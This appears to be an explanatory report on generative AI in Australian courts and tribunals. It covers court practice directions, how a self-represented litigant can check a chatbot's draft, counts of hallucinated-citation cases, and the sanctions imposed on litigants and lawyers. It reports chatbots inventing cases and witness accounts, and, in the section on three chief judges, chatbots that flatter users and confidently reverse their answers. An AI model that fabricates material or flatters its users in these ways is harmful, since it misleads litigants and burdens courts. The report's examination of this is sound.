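Entering case information into a public chatbot is riskiest in family cases, because it is a criminal offence to tell the public about a case in a way that identifies a party, a witness or a child. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia (FCFCOA) fears that a public chatbot could repeat one user's information to others. The court also bars people from using AI to record or transcribe a hearing.

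As a precaution, the FCFCOA's practice direction requires people to turn off a chatbot's history and web search if they can. It does not mention that search makes legal answers much more accurate, as the American test by Drozdov and colleagues showed. A litigant who follows the direction may therefore protect her privacy but receive more invented cases.

The direction would be better if it allowed web search for general legal questions that don't include details of the case. As it stands, the safest course is to treat the chatbot's answer as a list of things to look up on AustLII.

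### Checking a draft before filing

Suppose a warehouse worker without a lawyer sues her former employer in Division 2 of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia. She says it dismissed her for asking about unpaid overtime. She wants a chatbot to draft a list of ten documents that support her claim and a submission that cites two cases.

An employee suing her employer must read an AI tool's terms of service and turn off its history and web search before she types anything into it. She can describe what happened to her, but she must leave out the payroll records that the employer produced under a court order. She should not include a colleague's home address or medical history.

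She has to decide whether the chatbot's draft suits her case. It may be about unfair dismissal, which is a different claim that belongs in the Fair Work Commission. It may also rely on American employment law or exceed the court's page limit.

She then looks up the first case on AustLII, by name and by citation. If the name produces nothing and the citation leads to an unrelated migration judgment, she must remove the case. She should also remove the sentence that relied on it, unless she can find a real authority for the same point. She must check any replacement the chatbot suggests as well.

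The second case exists. The draft cites it for the rule that an employer must prove why it dismissed someone, so she looks for that passage in the judgment. She needs to check that the judge was stating the rule and not repeating one side's argument, because a layperson can easily confuse the two. Any quotation must match the judgment word for word. She also has to compare the section of the Fair Work Act that the judge applied with the current version on the Federal Register of Legislation. It is harder for her to find out whether a later court has rejected the judge's interpretation.

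Next she checks every date, name and amount against a payslip, an email or her own memory, in case the chatbot guessed any of them. The Federal Court's practice note does not bind her in Division 2, but it contains two good tests. She should reasonably believe that she can prove each fact, and any evidence the submission mentions should exist and be before the court.

She needs to check the list of documents, which Ba did not do. She looks for each document, opens it and compares it with its description. Suppose seven of the ten match. Two more are rosters she saw at work but never kept. She cannot present them as documents she has, but she can explain that the employer should have them and ask for copies. She has never seen the tenth, a "Workplace Complaints Policy", and has no reason to think it exists. She deletes it, along with any sentence in the submission that depends on it.

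Only the Federal Court specifically mentions lists of documents, which must follow the form in its rules. The FCFCOA relies on its general requirement that material be accurate and authentic. That requirement covers an imaginary policy, though a specific warning would be more useful to a layperson.

She does not have to declare that she used a chatbot, but if asked, she should be able to explain which tool she used and how she checked its work. She turned off the history, so she may have no record of the conversation and should make notes as she goes. When she signs and files the documents, she tells the court that she considers them accurate, appropriate and complete. The FCFCOA will not accept misunderstanding AI as an excuse.

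Some steps would change in another court. If she sued over her employment contract in the NSW Supreme Court, she would have to include the statement about her references in the submission itself. In the Victorian Supreme Court, she would have to certify under the Civil Procedure Act that her claim had a proper basis, and be prepared to point out the passages the chatbot wrote.

Her submission could pass every check and still omit the argument she most needs. SC Gen 25 warns that AI may leave out issues that a party should raise, but a layperson cannot find a missing argument by checking the ones that are there. The FCFCOA treats advice on the strengths and weaknesses of a claim as a lawyer's job. Its rules can help her find a false citation much more easily than they can help her recognise that her case is weak.

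### The Law Reform Commission's influence

The Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the state on changes to its laws, completed its report on AI in courts and tribunals in October 2025. The report reached Parliament in February 2026. It contains eight principles, which SC Gen 25 adopts:

- access to justice
- impartiality and fairness
- accountability and independence
- privacy and data security
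- transparency and open justice
- contestability and procedural fairness
- efficiency and effectiveness
- human oversight and monitoring

Contestability means that people can challenge material that affects them. This is partly why a litigant must be prepared to identify AI-written passages and describe how she checked them. Opponents and judges can question a document more effectively if they know how she produced it.

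The commission also compared rules overseas, and some of their wording now appears in Victoria's rules. Courts in Alberta require "meaningful human control" when people verify AI-generated submissions. Singapore's courts expect users to be able to identify the parts that AI wrote and explain how they checked them. SC Gen 25 contains both requirements in nearly the same words and, according to Hall & Wilcox, so does the County Court's note.

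The Victorian courts clearly drew on the commission's findings, and the Federal Court cites its report when discussing the risks of public and closed tools. The FCFCOA's practice direction does not mention the commission, and credits its definitions to an Australian government agency, the OECD and the Queensland courts, among others. Hall & Wilcox therefore go too far when they write that four courts drew on the commission's findings.

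Australian courts all emphasise personal responsibility, but they agree much less about evidence and disclosure. The firm's claim of a "clear consensus" is therefore right about the first but much less so about the other two. The commission found no common approach across the country when it wrote its report.

It recommended consistent guidelines for all Victorian courts and the state's civil and administrative tribunal. The Supreme and County Courts now largely agree, and the tribunal has its own practice note. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's June list contains none for the Magistrates' Court. In NSW, several courts and tribunals have instead adopted SC Gen 23. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) adopts it along with any future amendments the Supreme Court makes.

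More rules have followed. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal government decisions, adopted a practice direction on generative AI in September (Carolino, 2026, *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings*). Tasmania's Supreme Court released guidelines in October (Carolino, 2026, *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use*). A Federal Court judge has expressed concern that judges and tribunal members do not share the same understanding of AI, its uses or its risks (quoted in Neilson, 2026, *‘Lack of uniformity’*).

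People may not read the rules that courts publish. The commission cites a survey in which only 29.1% of Victorian lawyers had read the state's earlier court guidelines on AI. People without lawyers, who may go to court once in their lives, are even less likely to find such guidelines.

The Victorian Supreme Court's September 2026 practice note for self-represented litigants may reach more of them, because it covers the whole task of running a civil case. Carolino (2026) reports in *Victoria Supreme Court has new self-represented litigant practice note* that the note explains the likely costs, the duty to have a proper factual and legal basis, and where to find free or low-cost help. It also tells people to allow time for research, preparation and verifying their documents. A chatbot can draft a submission so quickly that someone who starts the night before a deadline can finish it but have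 no time to check it.

The note also contains a table of pseudo-legal arguments that Australian courts have rejected. The Federal Court of Australia defines pseudolaw as statements, arguments, beliefs or practices that sound like law but have no basis in real law. Such arguments circulate online, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user could express one in convincing legal language. A litigant can check her draft against the table even if she doesn't know which case to look up.

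## How common are such cases, and how do courts respond?

*GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, is the most detailed count of Australian cases. It is based on searches of public and commercial databases for court and tribunal decisions in ten jurisdictions, up to 30 September 2025. It includes cases where the official record noted known or suspected use of generative AI to prepare material for the case, and excludes those known only from news reports or commentary.

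Of the 520 cases found, 319 were in the United States, 87 in Australia, 57 in Canada, 31 in the United Kingdom and the rest elsewhere. Australia ranks second despite having only about 28 million people, but the ranking depends partly on what each country publishes. US federal courts put many case files online, so researchers can find errors in filed documents as well as in judgments. Australian case files are often closed to the public.

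Self-represented litigants had used AI in 68 of the 87 Australian cases (78%), lawyers in ten (11%), and others, such as expert witnesses, in nine. Lawyers made up a larger share across all ten jurisdictions, at 139 of 520 cases (27%). About three quarters of the Australian cases date from the first nine months of 2025.

The researchers describe four recurring problems in these cases: false citations, poor legal reasoning, documents with procedural defects, and so much material that it burdens the court and the other side. They note that all four existed before ChatGPT. Not all of the cases involved hallucinations.

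Damien Charlotin's worldwide database is narrower, generally including a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It held 979 cases in late January 2026 and 1,545 by 4 June, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). It grew by more than four cases a day on average, although some may be older decisions that he had only just found.

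Australian cases are a small part of his list. Of 50 entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, 43 were American and two Australian. The Fair Work Commission dealt with two fabricated cases in *Riley v Nuvei Australia Merchant Services*, and the Federal Circuit and Family Court dealt with one in *Lutfi v Tucker*. Both matters involved self-represented litigants.

The number of cases has kept rising in Britain too. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reported in October that his list of suspected and confirmed cases had reached 100. The UNSW researchers had found 31 a year earlier, though the two counts may use slightly different rules.

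### What the counts leave out

Researchers can count a case involving an AI error only if someone notices the error, the judge records it and the court publishes the record. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer cites in a submission a case that ChatGPT invented. It may be that nobody notices. The landlord's solicitor may point it out by email, and the tenant may withdraw the citation before a judge sees it. The two sides may settle, in which case there will probably be no judgment. The judge may decide the case on another point and never mention the citation, or may mention it in a ruling that the court doesn't publish.

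The UNSW researchers say their 87 cases are probably only a small part of the total. They add that when a court refers a lawyer to a regulator, it may leave the lawyer's misconduct out of its published reasons. In October 2025, the South Australian Employment Tribunal announced such a referral in a media release, and the case had not yet appeared in the official case records. The count may therefore understate lawyers' share of the cases.

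Both counts also concentrate on what people put before a court, so they are not designed to find disputes like *Lanmar*.

Even a complete list of errors would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If self-represented litigants in Australia had made 6,800 AI-assisted filings in the study period, 68 problem cases would be 1% of them, compared with 0.01% if they had made 680,000. Australian courts finalised about 1.2 million cases in 2023–24, not counting tribunals, so either number of filings is conceivable.

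Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) makes a similar point about the United States, where the 719 cases then in Charlotin's database were a tiny fraction of all litigation. It adds that undetected cases make the problem dangerous. An invented authority that nobody notices could influence a judgment, and later courts might rely on that judgment.

For the same reason, the 78% figure does not show that people without lawyers use AI more carelessly than lawyers do. If they made nine tenths of all AI-assisted filings, a 78% share of the problem cases would mean they made mistakes less often than everyone else. Their mistakes may also be easier to catch. Chief Justice Bell has said judges may legitimately ask them whether they used AI, and their opponents often have lawyers who look up every case they cite.

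Reported cases have risen since 2023 partly because judges who have just read a new practice note on AI are more likely to mention its use. But the increase is too steep for this to explain much of it, and ChatGPT only came out in November 2022.

The burden on courts depends on how many bad documents they receive, whatever the rate. Chief Justice Stephen Gageler of the High Court said in November 2025 that misuse of AI by litigants and lawyers had reached an "unsustainable pace" and was turning judges into "human filters" (Neilson, 2026, *Blame the chatbot*). AI can generate a false citation in seconds, but a judge's staff may have to search several databases to be confident that the case does not exist.

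### Comment, and submissions that judges ignore

In the mildest response, the judge comments on the AI use and decides the case as usual. The NSW Court of Appeal did this in *May v Costaras*, which later judges often cite. May and Costaras had bought a house in Queensland as an investment. After they separated, the trial judge gave Costaras a one-third interest in it. May appealed, arguing that he should have at least 95%.

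When Bell asked, Costaras said AI had helped prepare the script she was reading from. One passage relied on a 1905 English case about restrictions on the use of land and an Australian case about breach of confidence. Both cases are real, but neither was relevant to who owned the house. Bell told her that reading out such material was of limited use, but that this did not mean the court was against her. Costaras won, and May had to pay her costs.

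The judges were more worried about the effect on litigation in general. Justice Payne wrote that AI use by people without legal training was likely to add cost and complexity "without appreciable benefit". He suggested courts may have to manage such cases more intrusively. May was paying a lawyer to deal with arguments unconnected to his appeal, so the concern was reasonable even though he deserved to lose.

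Tribunals often educate these litigants as well. In *LJY v Occupational Therapy Board of Australia*, a Queensland tribunal suspected that a woman without a lawyer had used AI. Judge Dann asked ChatGPT about a case the woman had cited, a supposed 2007 decision of the state's Court of Appeal that does not exist. ChatGPT called it a significant case and described a dispute over a solicitor's suspension. Dann referred the woman to the Queensland courts' AI guidelines and warned that false citations could make the tribunal trust her other submissions less.

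Many judges also black out false citations in their published reasons. Three Federal Court judges did so in *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia* because they feared that AI systems would read the judgment and repeat the invented case as if it were real.

Judges may ignore a document they cannot trust. In *Bottrill v Graham (No 2)*, a defendant in the NSW District Court admitted using AI for submissions that cited non-existent cases and court rules. She said she had little time and was deeply distressed by the case. Her submissions also lacked the required statement that the references had been checked. Judge Gibson noted that courts usually ignore such submissions from people without lawyers, and warned the defendant not to put AI-generated material before the court again.

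A court can disregard a document and still consider the case of the person who filed it. In *Wang v Moutidis*, a self-represented defendant in the County Court of Victoria filed closing submissions that contained invented cases and invented quotations from the expert reports. Judge Kirton instead took his case from what he had told her at the trial and in a separate hearing for closing arguments. This was fair, but it was possible only because he had already argued his case in person. When a court decides a case on written material alone, the judge has no spoken account to use instead.

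### The pleading called "AI slop"

A court can also refuse to accept a document. Justice Stewart (2026) did so in the Federal Court on 28 August in *Barron v BT Funds Management Ltd (Leave to File)*, and the press reported the ruling in September.

Glenn Barron, a mechanic, stopped work through illness in March 2017 and claimed disability benefits under insurance that came with his superannuation fund. He had no lawyer when he sued the fund's trustee, BT Funds Management, and the insurer, TAL. Stewart had already struck out a 16-page, 56-paragraph version of his statement of claim, partly because it was repetitive.

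The next version had more than 400 paragraphs over 33 pages of very small type. It cited documents 112 times by their filenames on Barron's computer. Some of those documents were in evidence, but under different names, so nobody else could follow the references. Barron confirmed at the hearing that he had used generative AI. Stewart called this version a good example of "AI slop" and quoted an AI system's definition of the term as low-quality content that AI produces quickly and in bulk, with little human checking.

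He refused permission to file the document because it was likely to cause prejudice, embarrassment or delay. This test applies to any pleading, and the same 400 paragraphs could have failed it if a person had written them. He also wrote that AI can help people without lawyers present their cases better if they use it thoughtfully and critically. A day earlier, in *R&B Investments Pty Ltd (Trustee) v Blue Sky Alternative Investments Limited*, Justice Lee (2026) of the same court had considered using AI to make a class action cheaper and simpler, for example by preparing chronologies and summaries of documents.

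The harder question was whether Barron could continue the case. BT wanted the court to end the case against it. TAL opposed letting Barron attempt another statement of claim but did not ask for immediate dismissal, because it had not formally applied for one.

Stewart found a possible claim amid the slop in Barron's draft. Another insurer, AIA, had covered the fund's members until the end of 2017. On 1 January 2018, TAL's predecessor took over the policies by novation, which replaces an existing contract with a new one, and the terms changed. Barron said TAL should have assessed him under the old terms. To support this, his draft mentioned "continuation and automatic-transfer provisions" in about 16 paragraphs, but he could not tell the judge where those provisions were. Stewart saw a simpler argument. An insurer that takes over a policy by novation would ordinarily take over the liabilities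 too, so TAL might owe whatever AIA had owed.

Testing that argument requires the old policy wording and the novation agreement. Stewart thought it understandable that Barron had not produced them, since he would not have had access to them. BT and TAL had argued that no reasonable claim was possible, but they had not filed the documents either, which the judge called "regrettable". Romero points out in *Court refuses "AI slop" filing in TAL disability insurance case* that the old wording could decide the case.

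Stewart therefore let the case continue. He suggested that Barron, who was representing himself, serve notices to produce for the documents, which only the companies were likely to have. He also saw no reason why the companies should not simply hand them over. The companies in Ba's case had used the same kind of notice to ask for documents that Ba said he had.

The judge made no costs order because neither company had asked for one (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court denies leave to file pleading called 'AI slop'*). Barron lost about two months on a document he could not use, and he still had no statement of claim. If he had written two pages about his job, his illness and the change of insurer, the judge would have had a better chance of seeing his point.

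### Who pays for the wasted time

Costs orders are hard to interpret, because the loser usually pays the winner's costs anyway. In *Page v Long*, a self-represented defendant in the County Court of Victoria cited 13 cases, of which 11 did not exist. He had to pay $120,000 in damages plus costs. In *Khoury v Kooij*, a man without a lawyer cited several non-existent cases and statutory provisions in the Queensland Supreme Court. He lost his application and had to pay its costs. Both men would probably have had to pay costs if they had lost with genuine citations.

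Judges have tied costs orders more directly to AI use when the user was a lawyer. In *Murray v Victoria*, a native title case in the Federal Court, a junior solicitor working remotely compiled citations with Google Scholar, and most were wrong or did not exist. Justice Murphy ordered the law firm itself to pay the costs the errors caused on an indemnity basis, which covers more of the other side's bill than usual.

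In the migration case *JNE24*, Judge Gerrard ordered a lawyer to pay $8,371.30 personally. The lawyer had used Claude for research and Microsoft's Copilot to check the result, but Copilot confirmed Claude's false citations. He first told the court that he had done conventional research. Gerrard added that a lawyer must both confirm that a case exists and explain why it applies to the client's facts.

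The UNSW researchers say courts have also ordered self-represented litigants to pay costs when their conduct amounted to an abuse of process, such as persistent nuisance. Courts have rarely done so for inadvertent mistakes.

### Why dismissal is unusual

Many people who file AI-generated material lose, but usually because their case is weak. In *Finch v The Heat Group*, a woman applied to stop the law firm MinterEllison from acting against her, citing 24 cases in which judges had supposedly stopped the firm from acting for a client. All 24 were fabricated. The judge called this an "egregious instance" of misleading the court and dismissed the application, which had little else to support it.

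*Deysel v Electra Lift Co* comes closer to being a case dismissed because of AI. Deysel needed an extension because he had missed the deadline for a Fair Work Commission claim about the end of his employment. ChatGPT had told him that his former employer had broken several laws and had suggested various legal actions. It had also told him to consult a lawyer or union representative, but he did not. Deputy President Slevin saw no basis for ChatGPT's legal advice. He counted Deysel's reliance on it, together with the long delay, as a reason to refuse the extension.

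As in *Lanmar*, the harm began before any court papers existed. ChatGPT mainly persuaded Deysel that he had a claim, and that claim would have failed even with better citations.

In *Oberoi v Douglas*, the Victorian Court of Appeal dismissed an application for leave to appeal in March 2026 for reasons other than the AI errors in the papers. A solicitor had prepared the papers, which contained seven non-existent cases and 12 quotations that the judge's staff could not find in the cases cited. According to Neilson (2026), in *Disciplinary referral for lawyer caught using AI*, the applicant's side had made barely any progress in ten months, had repeatedly disobeyed directions and had left many of the court's emails unanswered. The client would probably have lost even if every citation had been correct.

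The law discourages dismissal. In *Barron*, Stewart summarised the principles from earlier cases. Courts let people amend their documents in order to decide the real dispute, not to punish mistakes. A judge should end a claim early only with caution and a high degree of certainty about how a trial would turn out. A false citation seldom provides that certainty, because it has little bearing on whether an insurer owes money or an employer broke the law.

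Courts usually have a milder option than dismissal. A judge can disregard an invented case and decide the dispute on the real ones, as Kirton effectively did in *Wang v Moutidis*. When a lawyer made the mistake, dismissal would mainly punish the client, who may not have known about it.

Courts will not let a plaintiff redraft a claim indefinitely. Stewart discussed *KTC v David*, in which a plaintiff had twice failed to produce an acceptable statement of claim. Justice Perram refused a third version and dismissed the claims against the defendants concerned, because someone who repeatedly can't state a case may not have one. An appeal failed by two judges to one. Barron came close to the same outcome. He avoided it because the missing documents might have supported him and he could not fairly have been expected to have them.

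Ba had neither advantage. He claimed to have the missing documents himself, and he failed to produce them by his final deadline.

### What happens to lawyers

A lawyer who files invented authorities has a further worry, which is the regulator that controls the right to practise. These are some of the main cases:

| Case | What went wrong | What happened to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Dayal* (August 2024) | An AI tool in legal software invented a list of authorities | Referral to the regulator, then two years of supervised practice |
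| *Valu (No 2)* (January 2025) | ChatGPT invented citations and quotations in a migration case | Referral |
| *Murray* (July 2025) | False citations in native title documents | The firm paid costs, with no referral |
| *DPP v GR* (August 2025) | Invented cases and quotations in a murder case | Criticism from the judge, who accepted an apology |
| *JNE24* (August 2025) | Two chatbots, one used to check the other | Personal costs order and referral |
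| *Re Walker* (November 2025) | Untraceable authorities in a dispute over a will | Reprimand by the judge |
| *Mertz & Mertz (No 3)* (2025) | A paralegal used AI to prepare a document with fictitious citations | Referral to regulators in two states |
| *Oberoi v Douglas* (March 2026) | Seven non-existent cases and 12 untraceable quotations | Referral |

Before the trial in *Re Walker*, Justice Moore did not recognise four of the authorities in the defendant's opening submissions, and his staff could not find them. The solicitor, who ran her own firm, corrected the citation of one and the name of another but could not find the other two. She apologised and said she had relied on AI-assisted legal research software (Neilson, 2025, *Reprimand for principal lawyer for using AI in estate litigation*).

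She argued that her conduct was not serious enough to count as unsatisfactory professional conduct, and that it would be most efficient for the court to deal with the matter. Moore found that her ignorance of the court's AI guidelines, and her failure to follow them, did amount to unsatisfactory professional conduct. But he agreed that the court should deal with it, and saw little use in sending the matter to the Victorian Legal Services Commissioner because he already had the facts. He reprimanded her himself under the court's inherent power to supervise lawyers, according to the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Re Walker* (2025).

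The reprimand left her able to run her firm. The solicitor known as Mr Dayal received a heavier penalty after a judge referred him to the regulator, although he had apologised and compensated the other side for its costs. In August 2025 the regulator barred him from running a practice or handling clients' money and required him to work under supervision for two years, according to the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *Commissioner update October 2025* (2025). The two cases are broadly similar, so the penalty seems to depend a good deal on whether the judge or the regulator decides it.

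A referral is more likely when a lawyer doesn't explain the citations. In *Oberoi*, the judge's staff emailed the solicitor twice to ask about them, copying the second email to her firm's managing partner. The solicitor then promised a full reply but never sent one. The judge said that without an explanation, referral was the practicable course.

Delegating the work is not a defence either. Barry Nilsson's *AI in the courtroom* reports that in *Mertz*, the court rejected a solicitor's excuse that a paralegal had used AI without her knowledge. The first version of the document carried the names of two barristers, one a King's Counsel, and the firm later replaced it without identifying the changes.

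Warnings and referrals have not stopped the problem. Snatch's *Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Judge Gerrard referred another set of lawyers in February 2026 over three non-existent cases. Public bodies also make this mistake. According to The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*, a ban on a convicted woman's contact with the media was overturned partly because a document used by Tasmania's parole board contained AI hallucinations. The state's Attorney-General asked the board to explain.

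### Do judges go easier on people without lawyers?

Courts treat self-represented litigants differently from lawyers when it comes to punishment. Gibson said in *Bottrill* that the approach courts take to lawyers may not suit a person without one, and Bell made clear in *May v Costaras* that he was not criticising Costaras personally. The UNSW researchers conclude that most misuse by self-represented litigants is inadvertent and that judges often respond by teaching them the rules. This is sensible because a solicitor has training and access to legal databases, and is paid and obliged to check their sources, while a layperson may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

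Charlotin's 50 entries from January 2026 show a similar pattern, though they are mostly American. Thirty involved self-represented litigants. Courts warned the litigant in 15 of those cases, and in one of the 15 also struck out the arguments. Seven cases have no listed sanction, two litigants had to pay money, and in one case a judge recommended dismissal. The other five litigants faced smaller orders, such as one to amend a document. Of the 18 entries involving lawyers, only three list a warning, and the rest include two referrals to a bar regulator, two financial penalties and one dismissed claim.

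A self-represented litigant bears the full consequences of an error. When a lawyer cites a false case, the client can often blame the lawyer and may get money back. In *JNE24* the lawyer refunded the client's fees in full. Barron had nobody to compensate him for the months he lost, and the woman in *LJY* risked her own credibility with the tribunal deciding her case.

Publicity is also uneven. In *Dayal*, *Valu* and *JNE24*, the judges withheld the lawyers' names, partly because they did not want to punish them further. Barron and Costaras appear by name in published judgments about their use of AI. Courts normally name the parties to a civil case, so the judges did not single them out, but internet searches for their names may bring up those judgments for years.

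The courts' leniency has limits. The litigant in *Luck* had apparently used AI in several of her many cases. The Federal Court later declared her a vexatious litigant, a status that restricts a person's right to start new cases. AI was at most a small part of the reason, given her long history of litigation, but it makes persistent litigation much easier.

### An accusation of hallucination that failed

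As judges and lawyers become more suspicious of AI, some will wrongly suspect its use or treat it as proof of more than it shows. *Federal Court rejects AI hallucination argument in defamation case* (Carolino, 2026) describes *Finnegan v Kemner (No 3)*, in which the Federal Court considered such an accusation in September 2026. The case did not concern invented authorities.

Finnegan was suing over statements that included an online post about an email he had sent in 2019. The post said he had been "trying to be anonymous and failing". Kemner's defence was that Finnegan had sent the email anonymously, and Finnegan admitted this in his written reply. On the first day of the trial, he asked to withdraw the admission. He accepted that the email did not give his name but said it was not anonymous, because it showed the sender as "External Affairs", a business name he used.

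Kemner objected that Finnegan's explanation for the original admission made no sense. She called it a verbose hallucination, typical of the AI he had used for almost all his recent communications in the case.

The court found the explanation plausible, though it could have been fuller, especially about when Finnegan had discovered the mistake. The change also fitted his evidence and a list of issues that both sides had agreed in July. The court concluded that he had made the admission by accident and let him withdraw it.

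Whether AI had helped write the explanation did not affect whether it was true. A wordy style may be a good reason to check a document, but Kemner needed to identify something false in the explanation. Finnegan still had to pay the costs of his application and any costs wasted because of the late change.

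## Does AI help or harm people who cannot afford a lawyer?

Whether a chatbot helps someone depends partly on what they would have done without it. The Lanmar directors ran a profitable company with about 40 employees, so they could presumably have paid for an hour with a company lawyer, and ChatGPT replaced that better advice. A worker who has just lost a low-paid job may not be able to afford a lawyer, so without the chatbot she would have only what she could work out alone.

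Many Australians are in her position. According to Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case* (2026), most of the community belongs to a "missing middle", earning too much for free legal aid but too little for a private lawyer. Those who do qualify depend on a service that is short of money. Bell (2026), in *The Legal Profession in Transition*, told a conference of legal aid lawyers in September that "the very limited resources available" made their difficult work harder.

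Lawyers are hardest to afford when a claim is small. Suppose a worker could expect $8,000 for an unfair dismissal and a lawyer would charge $6,000 to run the case. Each side normally pays its own costs in these cases, whoever wins, so she would keep $2,000 if she won and lose $6,000 if she didn't. Few people would take that risk, even with a good claim. If she used a free chatbot instead, she would mainly risk her time.

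A chatbot can also help someone without a lawyer by turning a jumbled account into a chronology, explaining in her first language what a notice to produce is, and suggesting which form to use. Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) reports that researchers working for the Fair Work Commission found AI also lowers the emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before applying. That matters to people who have just lost a job and have to write about it.

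### Three chief judges

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, strongly defended AI at the NSW Supreme Court on 18 August in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026). He said that almost every litigant now puts their problem to a chatbot before approaching a lawyer. His colleagues had found that many AI-generated documents from people without lawyers were generally better than such documents used to be. He accepted that they need careful scrutiny, as did the lengthy documents that earlier litigants wrote themselves. More people are bringing cases as a result, which Vos counts as better access to justice, though he thinks courts will need AI to process the extra work.

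England's most senior judge, Lady Chief Justice Sue Carr, similarly told lawmakers in June that some judges find submissions from people without lawyers easier to follow when AI has helped prepare them (Austin, 2026, *Justice Carr Says AI Helps Judges Digest Lawyerless Filings*).

Vos is right to compare AI-written documents with what litigants filed before. But he relies on colleagues' impressions, and better writing can hide the fact that the argument is no stronger. Justice Adam Hatcher, president of the Fair Work Commission, also sees benefits for access to justice, but he warns that AI submissions often look legally plausible while lacking substance, according to Information Age's *AI Floods Fair Work Claims* (2026).

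Vos called the usual argument about hallucinations "entirely flawed". He said that lawyers who file false material deserve punishment whether the error came from a chatbot or a trainee, and that nobody should use AI's work in a legal case until a human has checked it. This answer suits lawyers better than laypeople, who often can't check the work well.

Victoria's Chief Justice, Richard Niall, hopes for more modest benefits. In *AI and the Judicial System* (2025), he acknowledged the common criticism that Australian justice is slow, expensive and not accessible to everyone. He thought AI could give self-represented litigants quick, clear information about court process, and might one day help with the many small claims that courts receive. He regarded invented references as a practical problem that better habits and more accurate AI would probably solve.

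Most of that speech was about how judges might use AI, and Niall wanted humans to keep finding the facts and writing the reasons. In a later speech in 2026, reported in *Supreme Court refuses to be left behind on AI* (Neilson, 2026), he said courts should adopt AI to reduce the cost and delay that "threaten to undermine access to justice". Information about process is a safe place to start, because a form or a time limit is the same for everyone, but it would not have told Ba whether he had a good claim.

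Bell, the Chief Justice of NSW, has called his approach to AI "relatively conservative". In his lecture, Vos listed Bell's concerns, which include privacy, biased algorithms and hallucinations. Two others on the list matter especially to people without a lawyer: chatbots flatter and seduce their users, and they give an answer confidently, then withdraw it just as calmly when challenged. A lawyer may notice the reversal and look the point up, but a layperson has little basis for choosing between the two answers.

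*Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule* (Neilson, 2025) describes an example Bell gave in a 2025 speech. A colleague had asked ChatGPT how people saw him. It answered "conservative", which Bell said was fair enough, but cited a media outlet's legal analysis that did not exist. Bell said some of his concerns had grown in the seven months since his court's practice note on AI took effect.

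The title of Bell's speech to the legal aid lawyers includes the phrase "avoiding a tiered system of justice". AI could easily produce such a system if people with money have lawyers who use it and check its work, while everyone else files what a free chatbot wrote. Whether Vos's optimism about quality is justified depends on how many people rely on a chatbot without a lawyer.

### What the other side and other litigants pay

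Hatcher tried ChatGPT himself, entering that he had been dismissed and a few basic facts. In less than ten minutes, he had an application ready to file and a witness statement containing what he called "a substantially-invented story" (Dynamic Business, 2026). ChatGPT also gave an estimate of $15,000 to $40,000 for the compensation he could realistically expect.

An employer needs much longer to answer such a claim. It has to find the personnel records, speak to the managers involved and work out which allegations are real. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) reports that one employer has seen a nearly tenfold increase in contested dismissals since early 2024, which it blames on AI, and that companies are spending hundreds of thousands of dollars defending against speculative claims. These are employers' accounts, and some of the workers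 may have had good claims that they would once have dropped. Some employers probably also settle weak claims because settling costs less than defending against them.

Long AI documents can also hurt the people who file them. Capelin and colleagues advise employers that they may reasonably ask for more time to respond to long AI-generated claims. The worker then waits longer for an answer, and so do other people if the judge is busy with her case.

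On 7 October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal in Canada wrote about AI use in court filings in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, where a man without a lawyer had told her that he used AI for his submissions. Mach (2026) explains in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* that Griffin was concerned about court time. She did not identify any particular AI error in the case. Courts are receiving long, incomprehensible documents full of legal-sounding language, and Griffin suspects that AI wrote at least some of them. She has also noticed that filings have become more aggressive.

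Griffin warned that judges will not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Limiting explanations is a reasonable way to manage a judge's time, but it makes a long document riskier for its author. Justice Stewart found a possible claim in Barron's 400 paragraphs because he read them closely, and a judge with less time might have missed it.

AI is only part of the problem in British Columbia. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, told Mach that the province already had too few judges to hear the applications that come in every day.

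### How much of the Fair Work Commission's growth comes from AI?

The best Australian figures on caseloads come from the Fair Work Commission, where many applicants have no lawyer. Until 2023, it dealt with about 30,000 matters in a typical year. It received a record 44,075 applications in 2024–25 and another 44,039 in the first ten months of 2025–26, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026). The Commission expected its workload to grow by more than 70% over three years. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that it also has to cut its budget by about 11%.

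Hatcher thinks AI is the main cause. He called this "the only reasonable inference" in a February 2026 speech, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. He had noticed AI-generated language in many applications, and the Commission says changes in the labour market do not explain the growth. The growth also followed ChatGPT's release. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) adds that New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority report similar patterns. A change in Australian employment law could not explain the increase in New Zealand.

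The Fair Work Commission paid a consultancy, Pivot, to investigate. Pivot surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents (mostly employers) and interviewed 18 people, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026). About 40% of the applicants said they had used AI to prepare or manage their case. Most of these used ChatGPT, and about 60% relied on a free version.

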